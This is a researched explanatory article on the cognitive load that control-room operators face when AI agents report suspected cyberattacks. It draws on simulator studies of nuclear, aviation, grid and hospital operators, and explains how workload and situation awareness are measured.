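# Operator cognitive load when AI agents report security events to control rooms

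## What happens when an AI agent reports a security event to a control room?

A control room is a place where people use displays and alarms to monitor and control a plant, network or site. Power grids, waterworks, refineries, railways and guarded sites all have them. The operator is the person on shift who watches the displays and decides what to do. On an electricity grid, the operator follows voltage, frequency and power flow along the lines, switches equipment in and out, and talks by telephone to power stations and neighbouring control rooms. In a waterworks, the operator manages reservoir levels, pumps and chlorine. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, wrote in a white paper quoted by the American Public Power Association that real-time operation takes "increasing levels of cognition, attention, vigilance, knowledge, and abstract reasoning". NERC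 gave this as a reason why many in the industry are considering AI.

An AI agent is software that can choose its own next step towards a goal, such as looking up a record, running a query or writing up the result. Most of the agents covered here run on a large language model, a system that reads and writes text. When these agents investigate a possible attack on a plant and report to its control room, the person who receives their findings is already running the plant.

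### Alarms, alerts and two kinds of room

An alarm is a signal from the plant or process that calls for an operator's response, for example because a tank is too full or a breaker has opened. It is based on a physical quantity, and there is usually a procedure for dealing with it. An alert is a notice from a security tool that something may be hostile, such as a login at an odd hour or a command from an unfamiliar computer. It can come in while the plant is running perfectly, and it may well be false. An operator responds to an alarm by acting, but someone has to find out what an alert means first. If the suspicion is serious, it is a security event, which means a suspected or actual hostile act, cyber or physical, against the system that the control room runs.

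Security alerts are normally investigated by a security operations centre, a team of analysts who watch computer networks for attacks. They triage alerts, which means sorting the few worth pursuing from the many to close. An analyst can disconnect a suspicious laptop and at worst inconvenience its owner, but an operator who disconnects a pump's controller may no longer be able to monitor the pump. Handling alerts is also the analyst's main job, while the operator has to do it on top of other work. Much of the detailed published work on AI agents that investigate alerts comes from security operations centres, so its results apply only partly to control rooms.

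### One event, from sensor to decision

In an invented example, the night operator of a water company is filling a reservoir at 02:14 and has to stop the pumps by 02:40. At a pumping station thirty kilometres away, a network sensor detects a command from a contractor's laptop that raises the pressure at which pump 3 shuts itself off. The sensor raises a security alert, but there is no process alarm because pressure and flow are normal.

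Specialised agents then investigate the alert. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system for security operations centres. An orchestrator agent runs the sequence. A second agent picks which of seven standard investigations fit the alert, such as one for a changed credential or one for two logins too far apart for one person to have travelled between them. Further agents query logs and user records for each investigation, and a last one reconciles the results and writes a structured report. At the waterworks, one agent looks up the account and finds a valid password. Another finds no job for that night in the maintenance calendar. A third compares the controller's program with the stored copy and finds that only the pressure limit differs.

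A supervisory agent coordinates the specialised agents, combines their findings and reports to the operator. Here it has to reconcile conflicting evidence, since the valid password suggests a contractor working late and the empty calendar suggests something worse. Wei and colleagues settled such conflicts with a blunt rule that treats the whole alert as actionable if any single investigation calls for escalation. This guards against missed attacks but sends more reports to a person. Their system still had a lower false-positive rate on its test set than a single agent with the same tools, 14.2% against 24.9%. It was also slower, with a median of 152 seconds per alert against 45. That was within the target of about three minutes per alert in their setting, but a similar delay would leave the water operator unaware of the problem for about two and a half minutes.

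The report appears at 02:17. It gives a verdict (probably hostile), the evidence and a proposed action, which is to block the laptop's connection and restore the old pressure limit. It also includes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step justification that an AI system attaches to its finding, so that the operator can check the verdict. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) identifies two problems with relying on the trace. Traces arrive faster than anyone can read them, and earlier research cited in the paper found that they often don't accurately reflect the computation that produced them. Even an operator who reads a trace carefully may therefore be checking an argument that differs from how the system reached its verdict.

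The operator can now approve the block, reject it or ask for more information. Approving is less safe than it looks if the pump's readings travel over the same connection, because the control room will lose those readings too, and the operator may be the only party who knows the connection is shared. Rejecting is right if the day shift mentioned a contractor who would finish late and nobody updated the calendar. Asking for more information sends the agents back to work, and their answer interrupts the operator a second time, quite possibly at 02:39.

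| Step | The operator reads | The operator remembers | The operator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor raises an alert | Nothing about it | Pumps must stop by 02:40 | Nothing about it |
| Specialised agents investigate | Nothing, unless an agent sends a question ("is anyone at the station?") | The 02:40 deadline, plus any question still open | Whether to answer now |
| Supervisory agent merges the findings | Nothing | The 02:40 deadline | Nothing, though the merge fixes which evidence the operator will see |
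| Report arrives | Verdict, evidence, proposed action; the trace if there is time | The deadline, how pump 3 normally behaves, what the day shift said | Whether to read it now, and how much to check |
| Approve, reject or ask for more | Live readings from pump 3 | Which finding looked doubtful, what else uses the connection | One of the three, and whether to telephone somebody first |
| Afterwards | The effect of the block, or a second report | That a connection is down or a question is open | When to call the event closed, and what to tell the next shift |

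The agents now do most of the reading and searching, but the operator still has to remember information and make judgments, all within a few minutes that were already needed for other work.

### Load, stress and situation awareness

Cognitive load, often called "mental workload" in the research literature, is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment, such as a telephone number between hearing it and dialling it.

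In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit of working memory at about four chunks when people cannot rehearse the material. John Sweller's cognitive load theory, from 1988, is also based on a narrow limit. Conklin and colleagues, who draw on both, argue that exceeding the limit makes processing collapse rather than just slow down. A chunk is anything a person treats as a single unit, so "the reservoir fill" may be one chunk for an experienced operator and several for a trainee. Before reading the first line of the trace, the night operator is already holding four things in mind: the 02:40 deadline, the changed limit on pump 3, the contractor's unexplained login and the proposed block. The limit doesn't set a maximum number of alerts per person, because an operator can take notes and look at the screen again, but it is a reason to avoid reports that make readers remember a finding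 from the first page when they reach the third.

Stress is a different thing: the strain of facing a threat, or a demand that one may not be able to meet. Situation awareness is different again. It is what the operator perceives, understands and expects of the system at a given moment. Each of the three can change while the other two stay put:

- The operator runs a planned changeover of four pumps while taking readings over the telephone. Load is high. The operator has done this fifty times, feels calm and knows exactly what state the plant is in.
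- A manager rings to say that another water company is under attack and that there is nothing to do yet. Stress goes up. There is no new task, and the operator's picture of the plant is as good as it was.
- An intruder feeds old pressure readings to the display. The operator is relaxed, has little to do and is wrong about the plant. Only situation awareness has suffered.

During a serious incident, an operator's workload, stress and awareness of the plant tend to change together. Conklin and colleagues summarise research in which acute stress narrows attention and weakens working memory, although a moderate amount helps performance. But workload and awareness can also change separately, so when somebody claims that an agent "helps the operator", there is reason to ask what exactly it improves. For example, an agent could halve the amount an operator has to read and leave them with a worse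 idea of what the pumps are doing.

There are two ways to check such a claim. A structural evaluation checks whether a design has the parts and behaviour it specifies, for instance that no command goes out without the operator's approval and that a log records every step. An empirical human-factors test measures people's performance, load and situation awareness as they do realistic tasks with the system.

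### Where such agents are in use, on trial or only proposed

As of October 2026, there is little public evidence that AI agents routinely report security events to control room operators. Some agents investigate alerts for security teams, and others help run electricity grids, on tasks unrelated to attacks. What is true of grid control rooms may not be true of nuclear, process or transport control rooms.

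The nearest thing to a count is a Takepoint Research survey of people in industrial cybersecurity, announced in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). Of the respondents, 5.0% had agentic AI in production for some security function and another 16.2% had a pilot or proof of concept. These percentages are rough at best, because Nozomi sells industrial security products and co-sponsored the survey, and its announcement doesn't give the number of respondents. They also don't show who reads the agents' output. The most common uses of AI in general were threat detection, network monitoring and support for security operations centres, which suggests that the readers are more often analysts than operators. Only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity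 of operation.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies. The guidance covers operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. It places predictive machine learning close to the equipment and language models typically on the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. An agent on the business network will more naturally report to a security team than to the control room. The guidance also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, and that a human should be in the loop before AI actively controls equipment. It lists operator cognitive load among the known risks because false alarms from an AI system distract operators and can lead to further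 errors, but it does not include any measurements of that load.

Among power grids, the most advanced case is probably California's. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a 2025 prototype at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. Several agents behind a chat window check planned maintenance requests for anomalies and suggest next steps, and operators make the final decision. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* also calls the project a pilot. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that the system has since gone into production and analyses more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the software, so the claim that it is in production comes from the vendor, though Gopinathan himself presented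 the work at the conference panel that Khuhro summarises.

Like the invented system, the California system has specialised agents, a common orchestrator and evidence beside each recommendation. But a reviewer who opens a finished report in the morning can read it at a reasonable pace, and nobody hostile is behind a badly completed maintenance request. One of the agents comes closer to control-room conditions, since it monitors critical outages continuously and sends warnings as conditions change.

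Other grid tools are at an earlier stage. EPRI (2026), the electric power industry's research institute, has put an alarm-triage tool called aLLarMa online for anyone to test. It ranks alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) says only that decision support "can assist" operators with real-time recommendations. The US government laboratory NREL, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), has worked on the idea for longer, and its *eGridGPT* (2024) describes itself as the first research effort to apply large language models in a grid control room. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, shows an alarm dashboard from the same project that runs on a local AI model, and lists the obstacles. For example, non-disclosure agreements keep grid data out of training sets, and AI output is probabilistic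 while the grid obeys physical laws.

Restrictions on cloud services are another obstacle, but sources disagree on how strict they are. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) says that NERC's security standards currently allow no cloud service, while Khuhro reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another government laboratory, pointed to demonstrated ways of building compliant cloud applications for control rooms. If the standards do prohibit all cloud services, a control room can use only models that run on its own machines, which rules out many of the strongest ones.

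Most research on security agents does not cover control rooms. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) examines whether a language model with limited freedom of action can query the right logs and tell true alerts from false ones, for security operations centres whose analysts can investigate only some of the alerts they receive. Like CORTEX, it measures the agents' performance but not the analysts' workload. The designs closest to the night at the waterworks are proposals. Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues, in *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, have built a supervisory agent for small modular reactors that runs only in simulation. Conklin and colleagues propose using a submarine's telemetry to estimate how busy the crew is before a report goes to the sailor on watch. They describe their central claim,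 that such telemetry predicts how well people review reports, as a hypothesis still to be tested.

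## What does a security event demand of operators that a fault does not?

When a pump breaks down, the night operator at the waterworks can usually trust the instruments around it. The pump won't break again in some new way because somebody restarted it, and engineers have probably written a procedure for that kind of breakdown. After a hostile act, the pressure reading may be false and there may be no procedure to follow. The intruder may notice that the operator has restored the old limit on pump 3, and change it again. Someone also has to call the security team, who may never have seen a pumping station.

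The false reading is probably the hardest of these to deal with, because it weakens the usual way of checking. Two gauges rarely fail by chance in the same way at the same minute, so an operator who sees them agree has good reason to believe both. But an intruder who can alter both can make them agree. *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes, for aircraft, between the random mechanical, electronic or human failures that safety-oriented design deals with and deliberate attempts to subvert a system. To detect a false reading, the operator needs a source of information that the intruder can't reach. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) notes that nuclear operators have some, such as analogue displays in the control room and local displays out in the plant. But using a local display means sending someone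 to look at it.

In *Enhancing power plant safety through simulated cyber events*, Turner, Adams and Hendrickson judged the operating and emergency procedures in nuclear control rooms "likely inadequate" for targeted attacks. When Sandia National Laboratories, where Adams works, tested this with a real crew, the crew did better than that judgement would suggest.

### The Sandia and Idaho pilot

Sandia ran the pilot on a full-scope reactor simulator at Idaho National Laboratory, where fifteen linked panels represent a nuclear control room. The crew had two operators, one of whom acted as supervisor, choosing the procedure and calling out its steps. The other checked the plant and carried out the steps.

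Over three days the pair worked through scenarios based on two faults that both let cooling water escape from the reactor. In one, two valves that should be shut opened over twenty seconds and locked open. In the other, a relief valve stuck open at full pressure, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. For each fault the pair had one run with true indications and two in which instruments falsely showed normal conditions. The researchers mixed in unrelated malfunctions so that the pair wouldn't learn to expect the two leaks.

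Adams and her co-authors predicted that false indications would make the plant less safe, raise the crew's load and lower the crew's opinion of its own performance. They measured load with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. None of the predictions came true. The reactor core had enough cooling in every scenario, and neither the load ratings nor the performance ratings differed significantly between true and false displays. With the two open valves, the crew reported more load when the displays were true. With the relief valve, the ratings differed in the predicted direction, but by less than a point.

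This is very weak evidence on whether false displays add to operators' load. Two people filled in a form after a handful of runs, and a sample that small can miss even a large effect. The crew also did the true-display runs first, on a day when they were still having trouble finding the right panels, so the unfamiliar room raised the baseline ratings. False displays would then have raised the ratings above that baseline only if they added more load than the crew shed by learning the room.

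The crew also changed its strategy partway through. On the first day the two operators tried to work out what was wrong with the plant, but they later decided that this was unrealistic and simply followed the procedures. The true-display runs therefore included the hard work of diagnosis, which was mostly absent from the later runs. The researchers also had to discard one of the questionnaire's six scales, because the operators realised halfway through the experiment that they had been reading it backwards.

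A slide presentation by Adams (2019), also titled *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, adds that the plant's automation sometimes intervened before the operators did. The finding that the plant stayed safe therefore reflects both the crew and the protection system. Load may also not have been the right thing to measure. An operator who believes a false normal reading has less to do, so a completely successful deception might lower the load score.

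The two operators' comments are more useful than their ratings. They said their job is to follow procedures and keep the plant safe, and that they generally don't diagnose anything until the plant is stable, when an incident response team takes over. They noticed that some indicators were wrong, and in one scenario joked that "it could be a cyber-attack", but they carried on with the procedure.

That habit is sensible because a procedure that cools the core is worth following whatever caused the leak. But operators need enough true readings to choose the right procedure, and Adams lists misleading them into the wrong one as a subject for future work. An agent's warning that two particular gauges couldn't be trusted might have helped this crew at once, whereas a verdict of "probably hostile" would have been about a question they had deliberately put off.

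### Noticing without suspecting

A pilot study in the Institute for Energy Technology's (IFE) reactor control-room simulator at Halden, Norway, found a similar gap between seeing that something is wrong and suspecting an attack. *Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) summarises the pilot, which Nystad published with Katta and Simensen as *What happens in a control room during a cybersecurity attack?* In the scenario, the reactor pressure rose but the pressure readings didn't change. The operator detected the problem from knowing how a reactor normally behaves and used existing safety procedures to bring the plant to a safe state, but didn't think of an attack. After learning that there might be one, the operator began to doubt some of the other information on the displays.

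That doubt is reasonable, but it adds to the operator's work. The operator had only one strange reading to explain before the warning, but afterwards needed a reason to believe every reading, including the correct ones.

IFE then studied five licensed air traffic controllers in an online table-top exercise, with still pictures of a radar display and people playing the pilots (Nystad, Simensen and Raspotnig, 2021, *Investigating operative cybersecurity awareness in air traffic control*). The scenarios went from normal traffic to apparent technical trouble, then to aircraft with plainly wrong altitudes, and finally to duplicate aircraft and a message from the intruders on the screen. According to Nystad (2023), in *The operator's role in cybersecurity*, the controllers did not suspect an attack until the last scenario. The event raised their workload and reduced their overview of the situation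 and their trust in the technical systems. But each scenario was stranger than the one before, so some of the extra workload may have come from having more to sort out, whatever the cause. When the controllers realised that somebody meant harm, they changed their goal to letting the aircraft land on their own.

IFE tested one remedy, warning operators beforehand, with eight nuclear operators. Each worked alone through four ambiguous scenarios and received a warning of a possible cyber incident before the last two. Their ratings of workload, confidence and understanding did not differ significantly with and without the warning. The warning may still have had some effect, since three operators voiced a suspicion of an attack in four of the sixteen warned runs, and none did in the sixteen unwarned runs. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and because the warned runs always came last,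 practice could have hidden a rise in load, as it could have in Idaho.

The most worrying results come from *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021), in which 20 intensive care nurses worked in a simulated ward where the monitors falsely showed dangerously low blood pressure. The patients, played by actors, said they felt fine. The false alarms first came one patient at a time, about a minute and a half apart, and no nurse rejected the readings at that stage. Twelve of the 20 stopped trusting the monitors, but only when all six sounded together. Of the other eight, four gave up in uncertainty and four went on giving treatment that would have harmed a real patient. Three of the eight had recognised a technical fault in one patient's monitor but hadn't considered that the whole network might be wrong.

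Nurses can question the patient, an option reactor operators don't have. The nurses who recognized the false values questioned patients more in the last phase and spent more time at the central station, where they could compare all the patients.

### Two rooms that have to talk

Operators who suspect an attack need help from security staff. Nystad found that control room operators care first about safety and deal with a physical process, while staff in security operations centres care about security and deal with an abstract digital one. In the Halden pilot, the two groups lacked a common language for discussing risk, and the control room had little information about the state of its own computer systems.

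Nystad reports interviews with 20 nuclear operators and operational managers from four crews in the United States and Sweden. The interviews suggest that an operator who suspected a cyber incident would try to verify the indication and tell the supervisor, who would tell the IT or security staff. None of the crews had operator-level procedures for cyber incidents, so all four said they would use their existing operating procedures. Some expected to act on advice from the security staff.

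DNV (2023), a Norwegian risk-management company, also lists retrieving log files from the plant's systems for the security operations centre as a control-room duty. An operator may therefore have to fetch evidence for someone else during an attack while still running the plant. Neither the added load nor the delay has been measured well. Simensen, Toppe and Jørgensen (2023) acknowledge in *Lessons learned from performing cyber-security research on critical infrastructures* that the security centre's side of the conversation always followed a script in the Halden operator experiments. The experiments therefore did not test what happens when the centre misunderstands a question or asks for the wrong file.

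### Does an attack raise the load?

A cyber-attack often increases operators' workload, though the effect depends on what the attack does to the displays. False alarms create work for the operator, while false normal readings hide it, at least for a while. Smith and colleagues studied false alarms with 30 Airbus A320 pilots in a flight simulator. False warnings and misleading guidance from three safety-related systems increased workload and led to missed approaches, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions. In 38% of cases the pilots switched the affected system off entirely, which stops the false warnings but also any true ones that might follow. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, also found that pilots under attack had a heavier workload and weaker trust than pilots who weren't.

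Evidence from a power grid is more limited but more relevant. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022) describes two Australian operators' annual training, which included a cyberattack that fed them erroneous data from a power company's stations. The operators rated their cognitive load from 0 to 100 for each phase.

| Training scenario | Operator | Routine work at the start | After the first disturbance |
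|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of two state networks | Under 1 year's experience | 7 | 84 |
| | 15 years' experience | 28 | 55 |
| Cyberattack | Under 1 year's experience | 71 | 15 |
| | 15 years' experience | 59 | 81 |
| Tasmanian bushfire | Under 1 year's experience | 10 | 53 |
| | 15 years' experience | 31 | 80 |

After the discovery of the attack, the ratings went in opposite directions, probably because the experienced operator took over most of the response. The first column of numbers is more striking because it shows that both operators were already working hard before anything had happened, which they weren't in the other two sessions. Afzal and colleagues suspect that the two were searching the data for anomalies in addition to their normal work. If so, watching for attacks adds to operators' workload, and a control room that tells them to stay suspicious all night will add that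 work even on nights when nobody attacks. Two people in one training session are too few to establish this.

Natural disasters can easily be more work for operators than hostile acts. The experienced operator's workload rating was higher later in the bushfire scenario than during the attack. It reached 100, with a comment that there was more to do than the operator could manage.

Training may reduce these demands. *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, a simulator study of eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers, suggests that briefings and videos about realistic attacks improved their ability to respond. Workload and stress stayed acceptable on average and seemed to vary with traffic volume and attack frequency.

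### What operators met in real attacks

Real incidents span the same range, from hidden attacks to obvious ones. Adams and her co-authors recount how Stuxnet, malicious software that reached an Iranian nuclear facility, took control of the centrifuges. The control-room displays falsely showed normal operation, so the staff had no visible reason to intervene.

Kim Zetter's account in *Wired* (2016) describes an operator at a regional electricity company in Ukraine who, in December 2015, watched the cursor move across his screen on its own and open circuit breakers at a substation. His mouse no longer responded, and then the system logged him out. More than 200,000 people lost power, and crews restored it by going to substations and closing breakers by hand. The operator understood the situation fairly well but could no longer act on it from his chair, so the remaining work had to be done by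 telephone and by driving to sites.

A more recent case is closer to Stuxnet. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for some four hours before anyone detected it. Nobody was hurt. The problem was that the event made no demand on the operators for most of that time.

### What acute stress does to judgement

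An operator who knows that somebody is attacking the plant may also be frightened. In laboratory experiments, acute stress has fairly small average effects on thinking. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled such experiments and found that stress reduced working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 42nd percentile. It reduced cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or tasks, by about 0.3. The effects on inhibition, the ability to ignore distractions and hold back a response, were mixed. Starcke and Brand (2016) combined experiments on decisions under uncertainty and found that stressed people made slightly worse choices and took more risks, with an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations.

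It is hard to know how well these figures apply to a control room. In typical experiments, volunteers give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water. A night-long attack on a water supply is more serious, but operators, unlike the volunteers, train for emergencies. Averages also hide the cases that matter most. Under stress, the water operator's attention could narrow in a way that helps them stop the pumps at 02:40 but leaves the odd reading on pump 3 unexamined.

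In the hospital experiment, the nurses who recognised the false readings showed fewer signs of stress than those who didn't. Being calm may have helped them notice the problem, but noticing it could also have calmed them, since it must be a relief to conclude that six patients are well and the monitors are broken.

The claim that moderate stress improves performance, which Conklin and colleagues repeat, is less well supported than its popularity suggests. It goes back to a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between a lighter and a darker box, giving them electric shocks for mistakes. The mice learned fastest with a moderate shock when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but stronger shocks worked better when the choice was easy. Later writers turned this into a general law about human stress and performance, though the experiment concerned how fast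 mice learn.

Studies of people at work have more often found that performance falls as stress rises. Muse, Harris and Feild (2003) defend the older idea that some stress improves performance, arguing that it never had a fair test because such studies seldom cover low levels of stress. They may be right, and a bored operator at four in the morning might well do better with a little more pressure. But an operator who has just read that the plant is under attack is unlikely to be under so little stress.

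## How is an operator's cognitive load measured?

Researchers can't observe cognitive load directly, so they infer it by asking operators how hard the work was, recording how well they did it, or attaching sensors to their bodies. Many also check whether operators know what state the plant is in, although that tests situation awareness rather than load. Factors other than load, such as a bright screen, poor memory or fear, also affect all of these measurements, and a hostile event introduces several of these factors.

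### Questionnaires

Researchers usually measure cognitive load with NASA-TLX, the form that the two operators in the Idaho pilot filled in. Sandra Hart developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, people rate it on six scales, typically by marking a line, and the researcher converts each mark to a number up to 100. Each person then chooses, from each of the fifteen possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of weight times rating, divided by 15, which is the total of the weights.

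Suppose the night operator at the waterworks fills in the form once the trouble with pump 3 is over:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 350 | 15 | 1,120 |

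The weighted score is 1,120 / 15, or 74.7. Many researchers leave out the comparisons and average the six ratings, a method called raw TLX. Here that gives 350 / 6, or 58.3.

Physical demand accounts for more than half of the gap between the two scores. The operator sat throughout the event, so this scale has a rating of 10 and a weight of 0. The low rating reduces the plain average but doesn't affect the weighted score, because its weight is 0. Without this scale, the plain average would be 68.0.

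Critics doubt that the weighting is worth the trouble. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites a suggestion by Hendy and colleagues that a single rating of overall load would give a good estimate, but defends the full procedure because the raw average can differ greatly from the weighted one in specific cases. That difference is also a reason for caution. Depending on the fifteen choices, the six ratings in the table can produce any score from 40.7 to 76.0, so two operators who gave the same six ratings could have scores 35 points apart.

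The choice between weighted and unweighted scores matters less when the same people rate two conditions. Fallahi, Motamedzade and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of operators’ mental workload using physiological and subjective measures*, studied operators at work in cement, city traffic and power plant control rooms. The weighted scores averaged 52.1 in easy periods and 63.4 in hard ones. Averaging the published ratings without weights gives 46.9 and 57.1. Weighting raised both scores by five or six points but increased the difference between them only from 10.2 to 11.3.

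A more damaging problem is the direction of the performance scale. A high number means more load on all six scales, so the performance scale runs from good to poor, but people easily assume that a high mark means they did well. If the night operator makes that mistake, the 40 becomes a 60, and the weighted score rises from 74.7 to 77.3. The error is small because the operator thought the night had gone only fairly well. An operator who was proud of the result and meant to mark 10 would mark 90 instead, raising the score from 70.7 to 81.3, which is nearly as large as the difference between easy and hard periods in Fallahi's control rooms. With this mistake, an agent that helped operators do better would appear to have increased their load.

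Researchers can make the same mistake. Fallahi and colleagues interpreted a performance rating of 60.0 in the easy periods as better than 56.7 in the hard ones, but lower ratings mean better performance on NASA's scale. The mistake matters little here because the two ratings are so close.

The form's long use does not by itself prove that it works. According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, the original publication reported a test of validity (whether the form measures what it should) but none of reliability (whether it does so consistently). Fallahi and colleagues cite good reliability figures from two later studies of intensive care nurses.

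Operators fill in NASA-TLX from memory after the task. Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) avoids this by having them rate their workload aloud from 1 to 5 while they work. However, each rating briefly interrupts them, and a single number doesn't show what was hard.

### Performance and spare capacity

Researchers can also measure the operator's performance, such as how long it takes to notice that somebody has changed the limit on pump 3, how many procedure steps go wrong, and whether the pumps stop by 02:40. Control rooms care about these results, but they are a poor guide to load. Good operators work harder when a task gets harder, so their results may not change until they can't keep up. Results also depend on skill and automation, since a plant that shuts itself down safely makes any crew's performance look good.

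A secondary task can detect the extra effort before the main job suffers. The operator also does a small task, such as pressing a key when a light comes on, but is told to put the main job first. Researchers compare the share of signals missed or the average response time with the results when the operator does the small task alone. Slower responses suggest that the main job leaves less spare capacity. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describe an earlier experiment in which operators did mental arithmetic during a simulated reactor shutdown. Those who reported more load on NASA-TLX also made more arithmetic errors.

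The method assumes that people give the small task whatever capacity is left. They may ignore it, or find it more interesting than the main job. In one of Watkins's experiments, students followed a reactor procedure while watching a set of gauges. They acknowledged the gauges correctly only about 60% of the time, yet rated their overall workload as very low. They probably had capacity to spare and didn't use it, or couldn't divide their attention. In either case, a researcher who looked only at the missed gauges would have concluded that the students were overloaded.

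An artificial secondary task also looks absurd during an attack, and experienced operators will drop it. A duty that is already part of the job, such as acknowledging minor alarms or keeping the log, is more believable. But a late log entry may just mean that the operator sensibly postponed it, rather than that they were overloaded.

### Signals from the body

Pupils widen slightly when people think hard. A camera measures their diameter in millimetres, and researchers subtract a resting value. But pupils respond far more strongly to light. When an operator turns from a dark plant diagram to an agent's report on a white page, their pupils will shrink even if the report is difficult, so a comparison that ignores brightness could make the report seem easier than it is.

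Heart-rate variability is how much the gap between heartbeats changes from one beat to the next. One standard way to calculate it, RMSSD, is to take the square root of the average squared difference between successive gaps. For example, gaps of 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds differ by 40, 30 and 40, which gives an RMSSD of 37 milliseconds, though a real recording would last minutes. Variability usually falls as load rises, but Watkins and colleagues warn that speech, breathing, muscle activity, posture and fitness also affect heart signals.

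Fallahi and colleagues tried to keep those influences out by asking the operators to move as little as possible and not talk to colleagues during each five-minute recording. Even so, neither RMSSD nor the other common measure of variability changed significantly between rest, easy work and hard work. Average heart rate rose from 77.8 beats a minute in easy periods to 79.7 in hard ones. But it was highest, at 80.0, when the operators were resting at the end of the shift, so something other than the task must have been affecting it. Another problem is that the study's test statistics imply more participants than the 40 operators it reports.

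Skin conductance indicates how much a person is sweating. Researchers pass a tiny current between two electrodes on the fingers and record how easily it flows, in microsiemens, or count the sudden rises in conductance per minute. Skin conductance responds quickly to anything that startles or excites a person, but also to a warm room, so it is a reasonable measure of arousal but a doubtful measure of cognitive load.

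An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and compares the strength of each with its level during a few minutes of rest. Harder thinking usually goes with more theta activity (4 to 8 cycles a second) at the front of the head, more beta (14 to 30) and less alpha (9 to 13). Muscles also produce electrical signals, so talking and turning the head can swamp the recording. Some laboratories add near-infrared sensors on the forehead, which estimate how much oxygen the blood carries in the front of the brain.

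All these signals can be measured without questioning the operator, and they change from minute to minute. Some designers therefore hope to use them, or substitutes such as the submarine telemetry in Conklin's proposal, to decide when an agent should interrupt.

### Checking what the operator knows

An operator with a light load can still be wrong about the state of the plant, so researchers often test situation awareness separately. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The researcher stops the simulator without warning, blanks the displays and asks questions. At 02:20 in the waterworks, the researcher might ask what the pressure at pump 3 is, why its limit changed and whether the reservoir will be full by 02:40. These questions test what the operator perceives, understands and expects.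 The score is the percentage of answers that match the true state of the simulated plant.

That scoring rule needs care in a security exercise. If the display shows false figures, an operator who remembers them all perfectly will still get the questions wrong. This result is correct, because the operator's picture of the plant is wrong, but it measures the success of the deception more than the operator's attention. To separate the two, a researcher has to ask both what the display showed and what the operator believes about the plant.

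SAGAT also depends on memory, since operators can't look at the screens while they answer. Operators who know where to find a pressure reading have little need to remember it. A variant called SPAM leaves the displays on and measures how quickly the operator answers. This suits control rooms better, because operators there already often answer questions by telephone.

Pausing is the more serious worry. In Endsley's own simulator tests with fighter pilots, the pauses had no clear effect on performance. A pause during a suspected attack could matter more, because it gives the crew time to think about an odd reading, and a question such as "Why did its limit change?" may draw their attention to the reading by revealing the change.

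Some researchers ask operators to rate their own awareness instead. In *Full Scale Evaluation of How Task-Based Overview Displays Impact Operator Workload*, Spielman, Hill and colleagues (2016) gave seven former Navy nuclear operators at Idaho National Laboratory a questionnaire called SART alongside NASA-TLX, and stopped the crews at three points in each scenario. Self-ratings are convenient, but operators who are confidently mistaken will rate their awareness highly, and a good deception makes operators confidently mistaken. SART also includes items on how complex and changeable the situation is, and the usual scoring subtracts them. A busy night therefore lowers the awareness score even if the operator understood everything, so the score again mixes awareness with load.

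### Why the measures disagree

The measures disagree partly because of noise, but probably also because of how attention works. According to Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people draw on several partly separate supplies of attention, for example for seeing and hearing, or for handling words and handling positions in space. Two tasks interfere mainly when they need the same supply. An operator can listen to a substation engineer while watching a pressure trend, but can't easily read an agent's report while reading a procedure. With several supplies, even good measures of load may not rise and fall together, as they should if there were only one.

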